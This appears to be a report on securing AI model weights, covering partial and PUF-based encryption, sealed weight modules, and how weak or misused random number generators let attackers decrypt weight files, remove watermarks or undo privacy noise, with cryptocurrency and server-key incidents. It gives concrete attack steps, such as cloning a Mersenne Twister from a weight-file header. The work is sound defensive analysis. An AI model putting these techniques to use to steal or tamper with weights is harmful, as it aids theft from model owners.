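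Cai and colleagues assumed that a thief would have to find the changed weights. Repeating the gradient calculation on the stolen model did not help much. The 1,000 weights with the largest gradients in each layer included only 14 per cent of the changed ones for ResNet-101 and 41 per cent for VGG-16, another classifier. Finding the right 20 out of 1,000 by trial and error could take up to $3.4 \times 10^{41}$ attempts.

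But the thief might be able to correct the effect of the wrong weights without finding them, by training the model further on a modest set of pictures, because at most about 2,000 of ResNet-101's roughly 44 million weights are wrong. Cai and colleagues did not test this. *Hardware-Dependent Encryption for AI Models* (2024), from the research centre SCCH, which developed a similar scheme, calls such fine-tuning attacks a "major threat" to partly encrypted models. Brown and colleagues' repair of a heavily compressed language model, described earlier, also suggests that these attacks could work.

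A running chip is also open to a simpler attack. Each layer's weights are correct while the chip uses them, so a thief who can read the memory at several moments can collect the layers one by one.

### Tying the weights to one chip

Anyone who steals Cai and colleagues' key can run the model on any suitable machine. A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids storing a key by using tiny manufacturing differences between chips. Software sends the chip a string of bits, called the challenge, and the chip returns a response that should differ from that of every other chip, even one of the same design.

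Dorfmeister, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2026), in *A PUF-Based Approach for Copy Protection of Intellectual Property*, use these responses to encrypt some of the weights. For each one, their software picks a random challenge $c$ and stores

$$p = f(c) \oplus w$$

where $f(c)$ is the chip's response. If a weight's bits are 0110 and the response is 1011, the file contains 1101. The right chip gives 1011 again and recovers 0110. A cloned machine might give 0011, which produces the wrong weight, 1110.

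They tried this on one layer in each of four small models that recognise digits, clothing, spoken commands and the sentiment of film reviews. Encrypting 5 per cent of the layer's weights lowered accuracy considerably, and about 20 per cent was enough to make the copies useless in practice. The file also has to record each encrypted weight's position and challenge, which takes 12 bytes, three times the size of a 32-bit weight.

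The tests used a simulated PUF, so they don't show how reliable or fast a real one would be. Dorfmeister and colleagues considered only a thief who has the file but not the machine. Someone with access to the machine could read the PUF's responses or copy the decrypted weights from main memory, where the researchers' program leaves them after loading. The scheme therefore suits a manufacturer worried about cloned robots more than one whose customers might attack their own robots. If the part that provides the PUF breaks, the manufacturer has to encrypt the model again for the replacement part.

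### Computing without decrypting

Homomorphic encryption lets a chip add and multiply encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result, which only the holder of the key can read. The weights would never exist in plain form on the server. But this typically takes thousands of times as much computation as ordinary arithmetic, and steps such as ReLU have to be approximated because they are not additions or multiplications. That may be acceptable for a small classifier but not for a language model that does billions of multiplications for each token. The owner would also have to decrypt every answer before a customer could read it.

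### A sealed module for weights

Gekker and colleagues describe a more ambitious device, the secure weight module, which would store the weights and do all the calculations inside one tamper-resistant unit. The experts they consulted ranked it eighth in importance among AI security priorities and confidential computing fourth.

The module would accept an input and return an answer, and offer few if any other functions. One area of memory would hold the weights and another the inputs and intermediate results. Fixed connections would let the chip calculate with the weights but not copy them to the other area. The chip would have no general-purpose instructions, and a separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything unexpected.

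Even the best TEE systems depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system, hypervisor or driver, so attackers would have far fewer components to target. Because it would be simpler than a GPU, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that its most important protections work. If someone tried to open the case, the module would detect this and erase its secrets.

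Banks and certificate authorities use sealed modules to protect cryptographic keys, but those modules contain fairly simple chips. A module for model weights would need the computing power of a full GPU. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to four years to develop the tamper resistance alone, if it is to withstand the most capable states, and expect the complete module to be several years from production. They suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10 per cent. A model too large for one module would also need protected links between several of them. Engineers must be able to update the module's software without creating an opening for attackers, and someone has to decide who holds the keys.

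A model's answers can also leak information about its weights. Decades of research support the claim that signatures from a well-designed key module reveal practically nothing about the key, but no comparable theory exists for a model's answers. Gekker and colleagues suggest returning only the most likely tokens, withholding the model's written reasoning, adding noise and watching for suspicious queries. However, as the section on recovering weights from answers explained, researchers have already got around a limit on the tokens shown, and customers can average out fresh noise by repeating a query. Gekker and colleagues regard distillation as an open problem for many uses, because it needs only the model's answers.

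## How pseudo-random generators fail when they protect weights

Encryption, masking, watermarks and private training all need numbers that an attacker can't predict, while AES-GCM nonces only have to be different each time.

| Random numbers | What a poor generator lets the attacker do |
|---|---|
| Encryption keys | Decrypt the weights |
| AES-GCM nonces | Compare two encrypted files and forge tags, if a nonce repeats |
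| The number $k$ in a digital signature | Calculate the signing key and sign altered weights |
| Keys for checksums of weights in memory | Alter weights without changing the checksum |
| Masks that split weights into shares | Recover weights from power use, as on an unmasked chip |
| Shuffled order of multiplications | Find the moment when the chip uses a given weight |
| The secret matrix of a watermark | Find the watermark and remove it |
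| Noise in differentially private training | Subtract the noise |

Software usually gets random numbers from a pseudo-random number generator (PRNG). Only some PRNGs and some ways of using them are insufficient for protecting weights, though hardware-security papers often say this of PRNGs in general.

### Seed, state and output

A PRNG starts from a number called the seed, which sets its internal state. At each step, a fixed rule calculates an output from the state and updates the state. One of the oldest rules is

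$$X_{n+1} = (aX_n + c) \bmod m$$

With $a = 5$, $c = 3$, $m = 16$ and a seed of 7, the outputs are 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 and so on. Each output is also the generator's whole state, so anyone who knows the rule and sees one output can calculate all the later ones.

The Mersenne Twister, Python's default generator, has a much larger state of 624 numbers with 32 bits each. Every output is one of these numbers after a scrambling step called tempering. Once the generator has used all 624, it calculates a new set from the old one. Tempering changes a state number $y$ in four steps:

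$$\begin{aligned} y &\leftarrow y \oplus (y \gg 11) \\ y &\leftarrow y \oplus ((y \ll 7) \,\&\, A) \\ y &\leftarrow y \oplus ((y \ll 15) \,\&\, B) \\ y &\leftarrow y \oplus (y \gg 18) \end{aligned}$$

The operators $\gg$ and $\ll$ shift the bits right and left, and $\&$ keeps only the bits that the public constants $A$ and $B$ select. The results look random enough for simulations, but the designers did not try to stop anyone from working backwards from them.

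A cryptographically secure PRNG (CSPRNG) has to meet a stricter standard. No efficient program $D$ may be able to tell its output $G(s)$, for a secret random seed $s$, from truly random bits $u$:

$$\big|\Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] - \Pr[D(u) = 1]\big| \le \text{a negligible amount}$$

One common design uses the seed as an AES key and encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Someone who has seen a billion outputs would still have to break AES to predict the next one.

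Statistical tests can't show that a generator meets this standard, because they look for patterns such as too many 1s, not for ways to work out the generator's state. PCG64, the default generator in the Python library NumPy, passes the tests that the US standards institute NIST publishes, but it isn't cryptographically secure. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) correctly says that none of NumPy's generators are, while *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) calls PCG64 secure.

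### Decrypting a weight file from its header

Suppose a developer encrypts a safetensors file by XORing it with the output of a Mersenne Twister, and an attacker copies the encrypted file. The attacker can predict how the original begins, because a safetensors file starts with a list of the name, shape and number format of each matrix. If the secret model is a further-trained version of a public one, their lists are usually identical. Each entry is roughly 100 bytes, so 25 matrices are enough for the attack, and a large language model has hundreds.

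1. The attacker XORs the known header with the encrypted one, which leaves the generator's output, or keystream. If the header has the byte 01111011 and the encrypted file has 11010110, the keystream byte is 10101101.
2. The first 2,496 bytes of the header reveal 624 complete outputs of four bytes each.
3. The attacker reverses the tempering of each output to get the 624 state numbers.
4. The attacker loads these numbers into another copy of the generator and runs it. It produces the rest of the keystream, which decrypts the weights.

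Cryptopals' *Clone an MT19937 RNG from its output* sets the last three steps as a programming exercise.

An eight-bit example shows how to reverse the tempering. Shifting 10110100 right by three places gives 00010110, and XORing the two gives 10100010. The shift brought in three zeros on the left, so the first three bits of the result, 101, are unchanged from the original. XORing them with the next three bits of the result, 000, gives the next three original bits, 101. The last two bits can be recovered in the same way. Cook (2026), in *Reverse engineering Mersenne Twister with Linear Algebra*, reverses the tempering by writing it as a 32 × 32 matrix of zeros and ones and calculating its inverse.

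A 140 GB file needs 35 billion outputs, which one processor core can produce in a few minutes. The attacker never learns the seed and doesn't need it, so the attack would work just as well if the developer had filled the entire state with perfect random numbers from a hardware device.

Leaving out the header wouldn't protect the file either. The top exponent bit of nearly every FP16 weight is 0, so the attacker can work out one keystream bit in every 16. Each keystream bit is the XOR of certain bits of the generator's state, so each known one gives a linear equation in those bits. The state has just under 20,000 unknown bits, so little more than 20,000 encrypted weights, or 40 kilobytes, should provide enough equations to solve for the whole state.

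An attacker can also run the generator backwards, as james (2010) explains in *Cracking Random Number Generators*. An attacker who can predict a passage in the middle of the file can therefore decrypt what comes before it. If the program had used the same generator earlier to make a password or a key, the attacker could recover that too.

Attackers can predict some generators from far fewer outputs. For xorshift128, another fast generator, four in a row are enough, and the attacker may not need to know the generator's rule. Hassan (2021), in *Cracking Random Number Generators using Machine Learning*, trained a small neural network on about two million xorshift128 outputs to predict each number from the four before it. The network then predicted 100,000 numbers from a different seed with every bit correct.

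### Guessing the seed

An attacker who can't work out the state may still be able to guess the seed. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values. The attacker tries each one and checks whether the start of the file decrypts to a sensible header. At a million tries a second, this takes 72 minutes at most.

Programs that use the time as a seed are often easier to attack. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, or roughly $2^{25}$, so trying all of them takes about half a minute at the same speed. A more precise clock creates more possible seeds, but the file's date may narrow them by showing roughly when the developer encrypted it. Prabhu and colleagues calculate that a ten-second window measured in microseconds contains only about $2^{23}$ possible times.

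A CSPRNG doesn't make up for a small seed. If a program runs a 32-bit seed through SHA-256, the resulting 256-bit key looks random, but it can take only about 4.3 billion possible values.

This mistake has been expensive for owners of cryptocurrency, which anyone who knows the private key can spend. In 2023 researchers investigated thefts from wallets whose owners had taken unusual care, including making the keys on computers that were never online. The owners had requested 256 random bits from a program called Libbitcoin Explorer. According to Milk Sad's *Technical write-up*, the program expanded 32 bits of clock time with a Mersenne Twister. When the researchers ran it twice with the clock set to zero, it produced the same 24-word recovery phrase both times, beginning with "milk sad". An attacker could try every seed in a few days on a gaming computer. The researchers estimate that thieves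 took more than $900,000.

Another product, Trust Wallet, seeded the same generator from a better source than the clock, but again with only 32 bits. Thieves took about $170,000. Dart, a programming language for phone apps, has a similar flaw in its default generator, according to the security firm Zellic. The generator starts with 64 secure random bits and discards half.

The attacker also has to know how the program uses the generator. The Milk Sad group first found about 2,630 wallets in one cluster by looking for a single key per seed. It found more than 227,200 after realising that whoever made them had drawn many keys in a row from each seed, according to its *Update #13* (2025). Somebody had already emptied the wallets by then. The largest loss linked to this kind of flaw occurred in 2020, when about 127,000 bitcoin left wallets associated with the LuBian mining pool, according to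 CryptoSlate's *No credible evidence US government hacked Chinese Bitcoin wallets*.

The same weakness can help an owner. Until 2015, the password manager RoboForm based its random passwords on the computer's date and time. *Breaking a Password Manager* (Schneier, 2024) describes how two researchers used this to recover a lost wallet password.

### Servers that shared keys

Seed problems have also exposed the keys that protect servers. In September 2006, developers of Debian, a version of Linux, changed the encryption library OpenSSL to silence a warning from a tool that checks for programming errors. The change accidentally removed everything that made the seed unpredictable except the process ID, a number that the operating system gives to each running program. According to the Debian Wiki, this left 32,767 possible random streams for each of three types of computer, or 98,301 in all.

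The flaw in Debian's OpenSSL library went unnoticed for almost two years. Affected computers could make only 32,767 different SSH keys of a given type and size, according to *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (2008). Engineers use SSH keys to log in to servers, so an attacker could make the whole set in advance and try each one. Keys made before the library was fixed stayed vulnerable afterwards. In *When Private Keys are Public*, Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009) scanned more than 50,000 secure web servers and found 751 with vulnerable certificates. Almost six months later, 30 per cent of those servers were still vulnerable.

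Small devices can run short of randomness even when the generator has no flaw. For *Mining Your Ps and Qs*, Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues (2012) scanned the internet and found many routers and similar devices that had made their keys soon after being switched on. The operating system had collected hardly any unpredictable data by then, so two devices of the same model could start from the same state.

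An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. If two devices choose the same first prime but different second primes, their keys might contain 143 and 187. Factoring a number of realistic size is impractical, but finding the largest common factor of two such numbers is quick. Here it is 11, and dividing by it factors both numbers, as 11 × 13 and 11 × 17. Heninger and colleagues obtained the private keys of 0.5 per cent of secure web servers this way. One family of IBM server-management cards chose from only nine primes, so it could make 36 different keys.

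### A hardware generator that nobody called

COLDCARD, a device that keeps Bitcoin keys offline, has a hardware random number generator, but for more than five years its software didn't use it to make wallets. The manufacturer, Coinkite, had written code to read the hardware generator and had turned off another version of the function by setting an option to zero. In March 2021, Coinkite switched to a new library. According to Block's *Predictable RNG Fallback and 32-Bit Reseed in COLDCARD Firmware*, a safety check in that library tested whether the option existed, not whether its value was zero. The software therefore built without an error but used a simple PRNG instead of the hardware generator.

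That PRNG took its seed from the chip's serial number and timers. Coinkite's *Technical Deep Dive into the Entropy Issue* (2026) estimates that older devices had about $2^{40}$ possible wallet seeds instead of the intended $2^{128}$. Block puts the number at 80,000 if an attacker knows the serial number and the device's clock starts from the same value each time.

Newer models mixed in random numbers from separate security chips, but kept just 32 bits of them. Coinkite estimates about $2^{72}$ possibilities for these models, while Block says there are at most $2^{32}$ once the attacker knows the timer values and how often the device has used the generator. The software also XORed the output with that of a second PRNG and hashed the result twice. Neither step helped, because anyone who could reproduce the inputs could repeat them.

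*Bitcoin owners rocked by $116 million hack* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that by 3 August 2026, thieves had taken about 1,816 bitcoin, worth nearly $116 million, from more than 5,200 addresses. Bitcoin Optech (2026) reports that several developers immediately reproduced the attack with help from leading AI models. Coinkite had asked an AI model to review its code a few weeks earlier, but the model missed the flaw.

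The software did use the dice rolls that owners added, so the company considers seeds safe from this flaw if the owner added at least 50 private rolls, which provide about 129 bits of randomness.

The same errors would expose a weights file, though none of these cases involved model weights. A thief can check a guessed key against the header or AES-GCM tag of an encrypted model, just as with a Bitcoin address.

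### Predictable masks and watermarks

An attacker who can predict the random share $r$ that masks a weight $w$ can calculate the remainder for each guess at $w$. In the earlier example, the weight was 11 and the chip drew 6 on one run and 14 on the next. An attacker who knows both draws can test the guess 11 by calculating remainders of 5 and 13, multiplying them by the inputs and comparing the results with the power measurements. Correlation power analysis then works as it does on an unmasked chip, so the owner has doubled the number of multiplications without gaining protection against this attack. Shuffling fails in the same way if the attacker can predict the order.

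A watermark in Uchida and colleagues' scheme depends on a secret matrix $X$. If the owner draws $X$ with a common software library and a 32-bit seed, a thief can generate the matrix for every seed and multiply each one by the stolen weights. The real matrix gives values that are all well away from zero, because training pushed them there, while a wrong matrix gives many values close to zero. The thief can therefore identify the right seed without knowing the embedded message, and then change the weights to erase the watermark.

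### One keystream for two checkpoints

Repeating a keystream is dangerous even if every bit of it is unpredictable. Let $S$ be the keystream and $P_1$ and $P_2$ two checkpoints that the developer encrypts with it. The attacker XORs the two encrypted files:

$$C_1 \oplus C_2 = (P_1 \oplus S) \oplus (P_2 \oplus S) = P_1 \oplus P_2$$

Suppose an 8-bit weight is 45 (00101101) in the first checkpoint and 47 (00101111) in the second, and both are encrypted with the keystream 11010010. The encrypted files contain 11111111 and 11111101. Their XOR is 00000010, which is also the XOR of the two weights. The attacker learns which bits of which weights changed between the checkpoints, without knowing the key.

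If one checkpoint is public, the attacker gets the other in full. A company might download an open model, train it further on private data and encrypt both versions with the same key and nonce. XORing the two encrypted files with the public version then gives the private one.

AES-GCM encrypts in the same way, so repeating a nonce has this effect too. Repeating a nonce can also reveal the secret number $H$ that protects the tags. In the previous section's small example, the encrypted blocks were 7 and 12, and the tag was 73. Suppose the software uses the same nonce for a file with the encrypted blocks 7 and 20. Its tag is the remainder when 40 + 175 + 100 = 315 is divided by 101, which is 12. The second blocks differ by 8 and the tags by −61, which becomes 40 after adding 101. So $8H = 40$, and $H$ is 5. With real files the equation can have several solutions, but the attacker can test each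 one and then forge tags for altered weights.

Software that picks 96-bit nonces at random will almost never repeat one if its generator is good. But if it restarts the generator with a 32-bit seed for each file, the chance of a repeat reaches 50% after about 77,000 files.

Repeating the number $k$ in a digital signature reveals the signing key. With the equation for $s$ from the previous section, two signatures with the same $k$ give

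$$k = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{s_1 - s_2} \bmod n$$

and anyone who knows $k$ can calculate the key. Even a slight bias in $k$ can be enough if the attacker has many signatures. Breitner and Heninger, in *Biased Nonce Sense*, used such flaws to compute hundreds of Bitcoin private keys, along with dozens of others that included keys for SSH and secure websites. A developer who signs model files with a flawed generator could therefore lose the signing key while the weights themselves stay safe.

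### Copying the seed or the state

An attacker who can read a CSPRNG's memory can copy its seed, which may be only 32 bytes long, and calculate every later output until the generator takes in new randomness. *GPUBreach* showed that secrets can be read from memory in practice by recovering an encryption key from a GPU.

A well-designed generator replaces its state after each request, using a calculation that nobody can reverse, so an attacker who steals the state can't work out earlier outputs. The Mersenne Twister lacks this protection. But even a good generator can't protect a key that is copied after it is generated. The key for the weights has to exist somewhere whenever a server loads them, and an attacker who copies it can decrypt the file.

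The copying can also happen by accident. Cloud operators sometimes start many servers from one snapshot of a running virtual machine. If the snapshot includes the generator's state, the servers will produce the same keys and nonces until each collects fresh randomness.

### A standard with a possible back door

Dual EC was a generator that the NSA persuaded NIST to include in an American standard. Its two public constants were points $P$ and $Q$ on an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together by a fixed rule. At each step the generator made an output from $sQ$, where $s$ is the secret state, and calculated its next state from $sP$.

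Working out $s$ from the output is impractical, but whoever chose the constants could have picked a secret number $d$ and set $P = dQ$. Multiplying $sQ$ by $d$ then gives $sP$, which determines the next state. The generator left 16 bits out of each output, so anyone who knew $d$ would have to try about 65,000 possibilities, which takes very little time.

As Dahiya and colleagues recount, researchers had doubts about Dual EC by 2005, but the security company RSA still made it the default in its BSAFE library. In 2013, documents that Edward Snowden leaked described an NSA programme called Bullrun, which aimed to weaken encryption standards. A perfect seed would not have protected BSAFE's users, because one output was enough to find the state. The remedy is to use a published design whose constants cannot hide a secret like $d$.

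### Generators in machine-learning libraries

Prabhu and colleagues examined 13 machine-learning frameworks and libraries. They found little agreement on which generator to use or how to seed it:

| Library | Default generator | Default seed |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Mersenne Twister on the main processor, Philox on GPUs | Operating system's random numbers, but the clock on 32-bit Windows |
| TensorFlow | Philox | Operating system's random numbers |
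| JAX | ThreeFry | None; the user has to supply one |
| Keras | Depends on the framework | The fixed text "global_seed" |
| TensorFlow's version of Keras | TensorFlow's | A number from 1 to 1 billion |
| NumPy | PCG64 | Operating system's random numbers |
| TensorFlow Privacy, for combined updates | TensorFlow's | The clock |

These generators are harmless for most training. A developer who shuffles pictures or sets starting weights usually wants results that others can repeat, and a fixed seed makes that easier. The generators become a problem when someone uses them for a key, a mask or privacy noise. Only two of the 13 libraries, Opacus and Diffprivlib, offered a CSPRNG for noise. Opacus, which adds private training to PyTorch, leaves its CSPRNG off by default to save time, and the add-on that the CSPRNG needs has had no update since 2021.

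Prabhu and colleagues describe how this could undo privacy in federated learning, where several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. A server combines their updates and adds noise before sending out the result. TensorFlow Federated seeds that noise from the server's clock and raises the seed by a fixed amount each round. A dishonest participant who knows the start time to within ten seconds has about 10 million seeds to try. With the right seed, the participant can subtract the noise and try to reconstruct the other organisations' data, so the privacy guarantee given by the developer's advertised value of $\varepsilon$ no longer holds.

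An audit may not catch a weak pseudo-random generator. DeltaSiege, a tool that looks for violations of differential privacy, reported about the same number of violations in Opacus with and without the CSPRNG.

Their own fix, RNGGuard, replaces unsafe calls to PyTorch's generators while a program runs. It supplies safe seeds for ordinary training and a CSPRNG for private training. On a small image classifier, it made ordinary training 47 per cent slower and private training 16.5 per cent slower. Preparing batches of images took up to 98 per cent of the time in the ordinary test, so the slowdown could be much smaller for a large model. A second mode, which also runs statistical tests on the numbers, made private training 650 per cent slower. Testing only one sequence in ten, in parallel with the training, reduced this to 108 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 55 without RNGGuard.

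### Noise that inflates a safety certificate

Dahiya and colleagues studied an attacker who alters the random numbers instead of predicting them. Their target was randomised smoothing, a method for certifying that small changes to a picture won't change a model's answer. The program adds random noise to the picture thousands of times and counts how often the model gives each answer. If the most common answer has probability $p_A$ and the next has $p_B$, the certificate covers all changes up to size

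$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a distance along the bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, $R$ is about 0.32. If altered noise makes the probabilities look like 0.99 and 0.01, $R$ rises to 0.58, although the model is no more reliable than before.

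They changed NumPy's generator to alter some of its own bits, for example by turning negative noise values into positive ones. The largest increase in certified size for any single picture was 81 times, from a version that made all the noise positive. That version failed NIST's simplest test every time on samples of a million bits. The two versions hardest to detect raised the certified size by at most 18 and 6 times. NIST's tests reliably caught them only on samples of more than 100,000 bits, while the recommended minimum for the relevant tests is 100 bits.

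The attacker must be able to change the generator's code, or change its output before it reaches the program. Neither a more secure generator nor a hardware one would prevent this, because the attacker changes the numbers after they are generated. Signed software and checks on the final noise are better defences. Dahiya and colleagues also argue that cryptographic generators are impractical for many machine-learning programs. RNGGuard added 16.5 per cent overhead to private training, which suggests that they are practical at least there.

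### What a secret 256-bit seed guarantees

The case for software generators starts with encrypting a file by XORing it with truly random bits that are used only once. Any file of the same length could have produced the encrypted version with equal probability, so the attacker learns only the file's length.

If the output of a CSPRNG replaces the random bits, any efficient attack that recovers part of the file could also serve as a test for randomness. The tester encrypts a file with bits of unknown origin and runs the attack. If it succeeds more often than guessing would, the bits probably came from the generator, because no attack can do better than guessing against truly random bits. But by definition, no efficient test can distinguish a CSPRNG's output from truly random bits, so no such attack exists.

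This argument holds even if the attacker knows the algorithm and sees as much of the output as they like. In the header example, an attacker would still learn 2,496 bytes of keystream, but these bytes would not help them predict the next one. The only general method left is to guess the seed. A billion machines each trying a billion seeds a second would need about $4 \times 10^{51}$ years to try all $2^{256}$.

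The argument assumes that the generator meets the definition, but nobody has proved this for any practical generator. Such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in mathematics. People trust AES because decades of attempts to break it have failed. A developer who encrypts the weights with AES relies on the same assumption, even if the key comes from a hardware device. Avoiding it requires a truly random key as long as the file. For a 140 GB model, that means storing a 140 GB key as securely as the weights.

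The word "insufficient" can therefore mean several different things:

| Complaint about a PRNG | Example | Does it apply to a CSPRNG? |
|---|---|---|
| Its outputs reveal its state | Mersenne Twister | No |
| An attacker can guess the seed | Milk Sad, Debian | Yes, if the seed is short or predictable |
| An attacker can read the seed or state | A key copied from GPU memory | Yes, and a key from a hardware device is equally exposed |
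| It can't create unpredictability of its own | Routers that had just started up | Yes; the seed has to come from somewhere else |
| It is deterministic, so an attacker can calculate its output | None, if the seed is secret | No |

The last complaint is wrong because someone can know the rule without knowing the seed. Determinism is even useful in some defences. Rinberg and colleagues' check on outgoing answers works only because a second server can repeat the same random choices. The complaint about unpredictability is correct, and a better algorithm can't fix that problem. A CSPRNG can stretch 256 unpredictable bits into enough keystream for any model, but those first bits have to come from a physical process, which can be as simple as rolling dice.

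## Hardware random number generators and what they add

A true random number generator (TRNG) draws bits from a physical process, such as electrical noise, so it can supply the unpredictable seed that a CSPRNG cannot generate. Some papers on protecting weights propose replacing software generators with hardware randomness altogether. In the American and German standards, a physical source provides the seed and a CSPRNG produces the numbers that programs use.

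### Turning noise into bits

Every TRNG starts with a noise source, a part whose exact behaviour nobody can predict. A common one is a ring oscillator, a loop of circuits that each turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. Because the loop has an odd number of these circuits, it can never settle, so its output keeps switching. Heat makes each switch come slightly early or late.

Next, a slower clock samples the loop's output at intervals. By each reading, the small timing errors have added up enough that the result could be either 0 or 1. Health tests check this raw data for signs that the source has failed, and a last stage called conditioning removes bias. NIST's *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation*, the American standard for this part of the design since 2018, warns that no other component can compensate if the noise source fails.

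### Counting unpredictable bits

Raw data is rarely an even mix of 0s and 1s, so a thousand raw bits are worth fewer than a thousand bits of key. Both standards measure their worth by min-entropy, which depends on the probability of the likeliest outcome:

$$H = -\log_2\left(\max_i p_i\right)$$

A fair coin flip has a min-entropy of 1 bit. If a memory cell flips 20 per cent of the time when someone hammers the rows beside it, an attacker who always guesses "no flip" is right 80 per cent of the time, so the cell has a min-entropy of only $-\log_2 0.8$, or about 0.32 bits. A 256-bit key needs about 800 such cells. The cells must be independent, because if two always flip together, the second adds no entropy.

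Shannon entropy, a more familiar measure, averages over all outcomes and is 0.72 bits for this cell. Relying on it would lead a designer to use only 355 cells for a 256-bit key, which is too few. An attacker who guessed that none of the 355 had flipped would be right with a probability of about $2^{-114}$, far higher than the $2^{-256}$ chance of guessing a uniformly random 256-bit key.

Testers cannot determine a source's min-entropy from its output alone. A NIST evaluation starts with at least a million raw readings. The tester also restarts the source 1,000 times and takes 1,000 readings after each restart, which can expose a source that begins the same way each time. *Bridging the Gap Between Standards on Random Number Generation* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2026) still describes statistical tests as only a sanity check. AES output made with a published key would pass these tests,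 although anyone could reproduce it. The developer therefore has to explain where the unpredictability comes from and why it should be as large as claimed.

### Health tests and conditioning

Noise sources age, and heat or a change in voltage can upset them. The simplest of NIST's continuous tests raises an alarm when the source gives the same reading $C$ times in a row, where

$$C = 1 + \left\lceil \frac{20}{H} \right\rceil$$

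The brackets mean rounding up, and the 20 keeps false alarms to about one in a million readings. For a source with 0.32 bits per reading, $C$ is 64. Another test counts how often a value appears within a fixed number of readings, to catch a source that has become too biased. A source stuck repeating 010101 could pass both tests, so NIST requires developers to add tests for the known failure modes of their design.

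These tests have to examine the raw data, because conditioning can hide a failure. If the source sticks at 0 and the device hashes the zeros with SHA-256, the result looks random but is the same every time.

One of the oldest conditioning methods, by John von Neumann, reads the bits in pairs. It turns 01 into 0 and 10 into 1, and discards 00 and 11. With the memory cell above, 01 and 10 each have a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the output is unbiased as long as the readings are independent and the cell's behaviour doesn't change. The method is wasteful, since 256 output bits take about 1,600 readings on average.

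Hashing wastes less, since it packs the existing entropy into fewer bits, though it doesn't create any. NIST treats the output of an approved method as fully random if the input's min-entropy exceeds the output's length by at least 64 bits. A 256-bit key therefore needs 320 bits of min-entropy, or about 1,000 of the cells.

### A physical seed for a software generator

NIST's series has three parts. SP 800-90A specifies CSPRNG algorithms based on hash functions and AES, and SP 800-90B covers the physical sources just described. SP 800-90C, *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, September 2025), sets out how to combine these algorithms and sources.

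The German counterpart is AIS 20/31, from the information-security office BSI. Its current version, 3.0, dates from September 2024 and for the first time lets manufacturers state their claims in min-entropy, according to Schindler, in *New AIS 20/31 with a focus on cryptographic postprocessing*. The 2026 comparison pairs the designs in the two standards roughly as follows:

| Design | NIST | AIS 20/31 |
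|---|---|---|
| CSPRNG that gets one seed from outside the device | RBG1 | DRG.3 |
| CSPRNG with its own physical source | RBG2(P) | DRG.4 |
| CSPRNG fed by system events such as mouse movements | RBG2(NP) | NTG.1 |
| CSPRNG that takes in fresh physical entropy for all its output | RBG3(RS) | PTG.3 |
| Several CSPRNGs on one computer, each seeding the next | RBGC | DRT.1 |

Every row includes a CSPRNG, even the fourth, which is for users who want each output bit to be backed by a bit from a physical source. AIS 20/31 also has a class for physical sources on their own, PTG.2, which requires at least 0.98 bits of min-entropy per output bit or a similarly strict level of Shannon entropy. PTG.2 output can still be slightly biased, and its bits may depend on each other. Barker and colleagues therefore advise against using it directly for keys or nonces and recommend using it to seed a CSPRNG.

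NIST asks for 384 bits of min-entropy from the physical source to start a generator at the 256-bit level, which takes about 1,200 of the memory cells. After that, the source is mainly used for reseeding. An intruder who has copied the generator's state can't predict its output after a reseed unless they also see the new seed. Reseeding from another CSPRNG doesn't guarantee this, because the intruder may have copied that one's state too. Under AIS 20/31, a DRG.4 generator must get fresh entropy after every 131,072 bits of output, which is enough for 512 256-bit keys.

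### Making a key by hammering memory

*EIM-TRNG*, by Zhou and colleagues, argues that software generators are not enough for protecting weights and says they are vulnerable "if the initial seed or algorithm is known". This is true of the seed, but a CSPRNG stays secure even if everyone knows its algorithm, as the previous section explained.

Their attacker might be another cloud tenant or someone who has compromised a driver. This attacker doesn't control the whole operating system, but can work out which pages of memory hold the weights and read what those pages contain. The goal is to make whatever the attacker copies useless. The method has five steps:

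1. The program loads a page of weights into a row of memory.
2. The memory controller writes data to the rows on either side and activates them repeatedly.
3. Some bits of the weights flip, a number of them unpredictably. The altered row, which the paper calls the encryption row, takes the place of the original.
4. The controller reads 256 adjacent bits from this row, choosing a stretch with many unpredictable cells.
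5. It stores these 256 bits as the key in SRAM, a small, fast memory on the chip.

The method also shuffles the original and altered pages, so that an attacker can't tell which is which.

Finding the unpredictable cells takes many trials. Zhou and colleagues hammered a row in ten sets of 1,000 trials, activating each neighbouring row a million times per trial. They kept the cells that flipped in some but not all trials of every set. The chance of flipping ranged from under 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent across cells.

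The team tested one type of Samsung DDR4 chip on a circuit board that let them control the memory directly, with refresh and ECC turned off. They say the method works on ordinary memory without modification, but an ordinary computer refreshes its memory, normally every 64 milliseconds. Two million activations at about 50 nanoseconds each take about 100 milliseconds. At that rate, the 10,000 trials on one row would take about 17 minutes.

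In tests of this protection, 50 page swaps in ResNet-20 and 80 in ResNet-56, both small image classifiers, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 10 per cent, no better than guessing. Retraining the scrambled model on 1 per cent of the training data (500 pictures), as a thief might, worked no better than starting from random weights.

### How much of the key is unpredictable?

Zhou and colleagues don't report min-entropy, and their method of choosing cells doesn't guarantee much of it. A cell that flips once in 1,000 trials could qualify as unpredictable, but it gives only 0.0014 bits of min-entropy. If all 256 bits of a key came from such cells, an attacker who guessed that none had flipped would be right 77 per cent of the time. With cells that flip 20 per cent of the time, the key would have 82 bits of min-entropy instead of 256.

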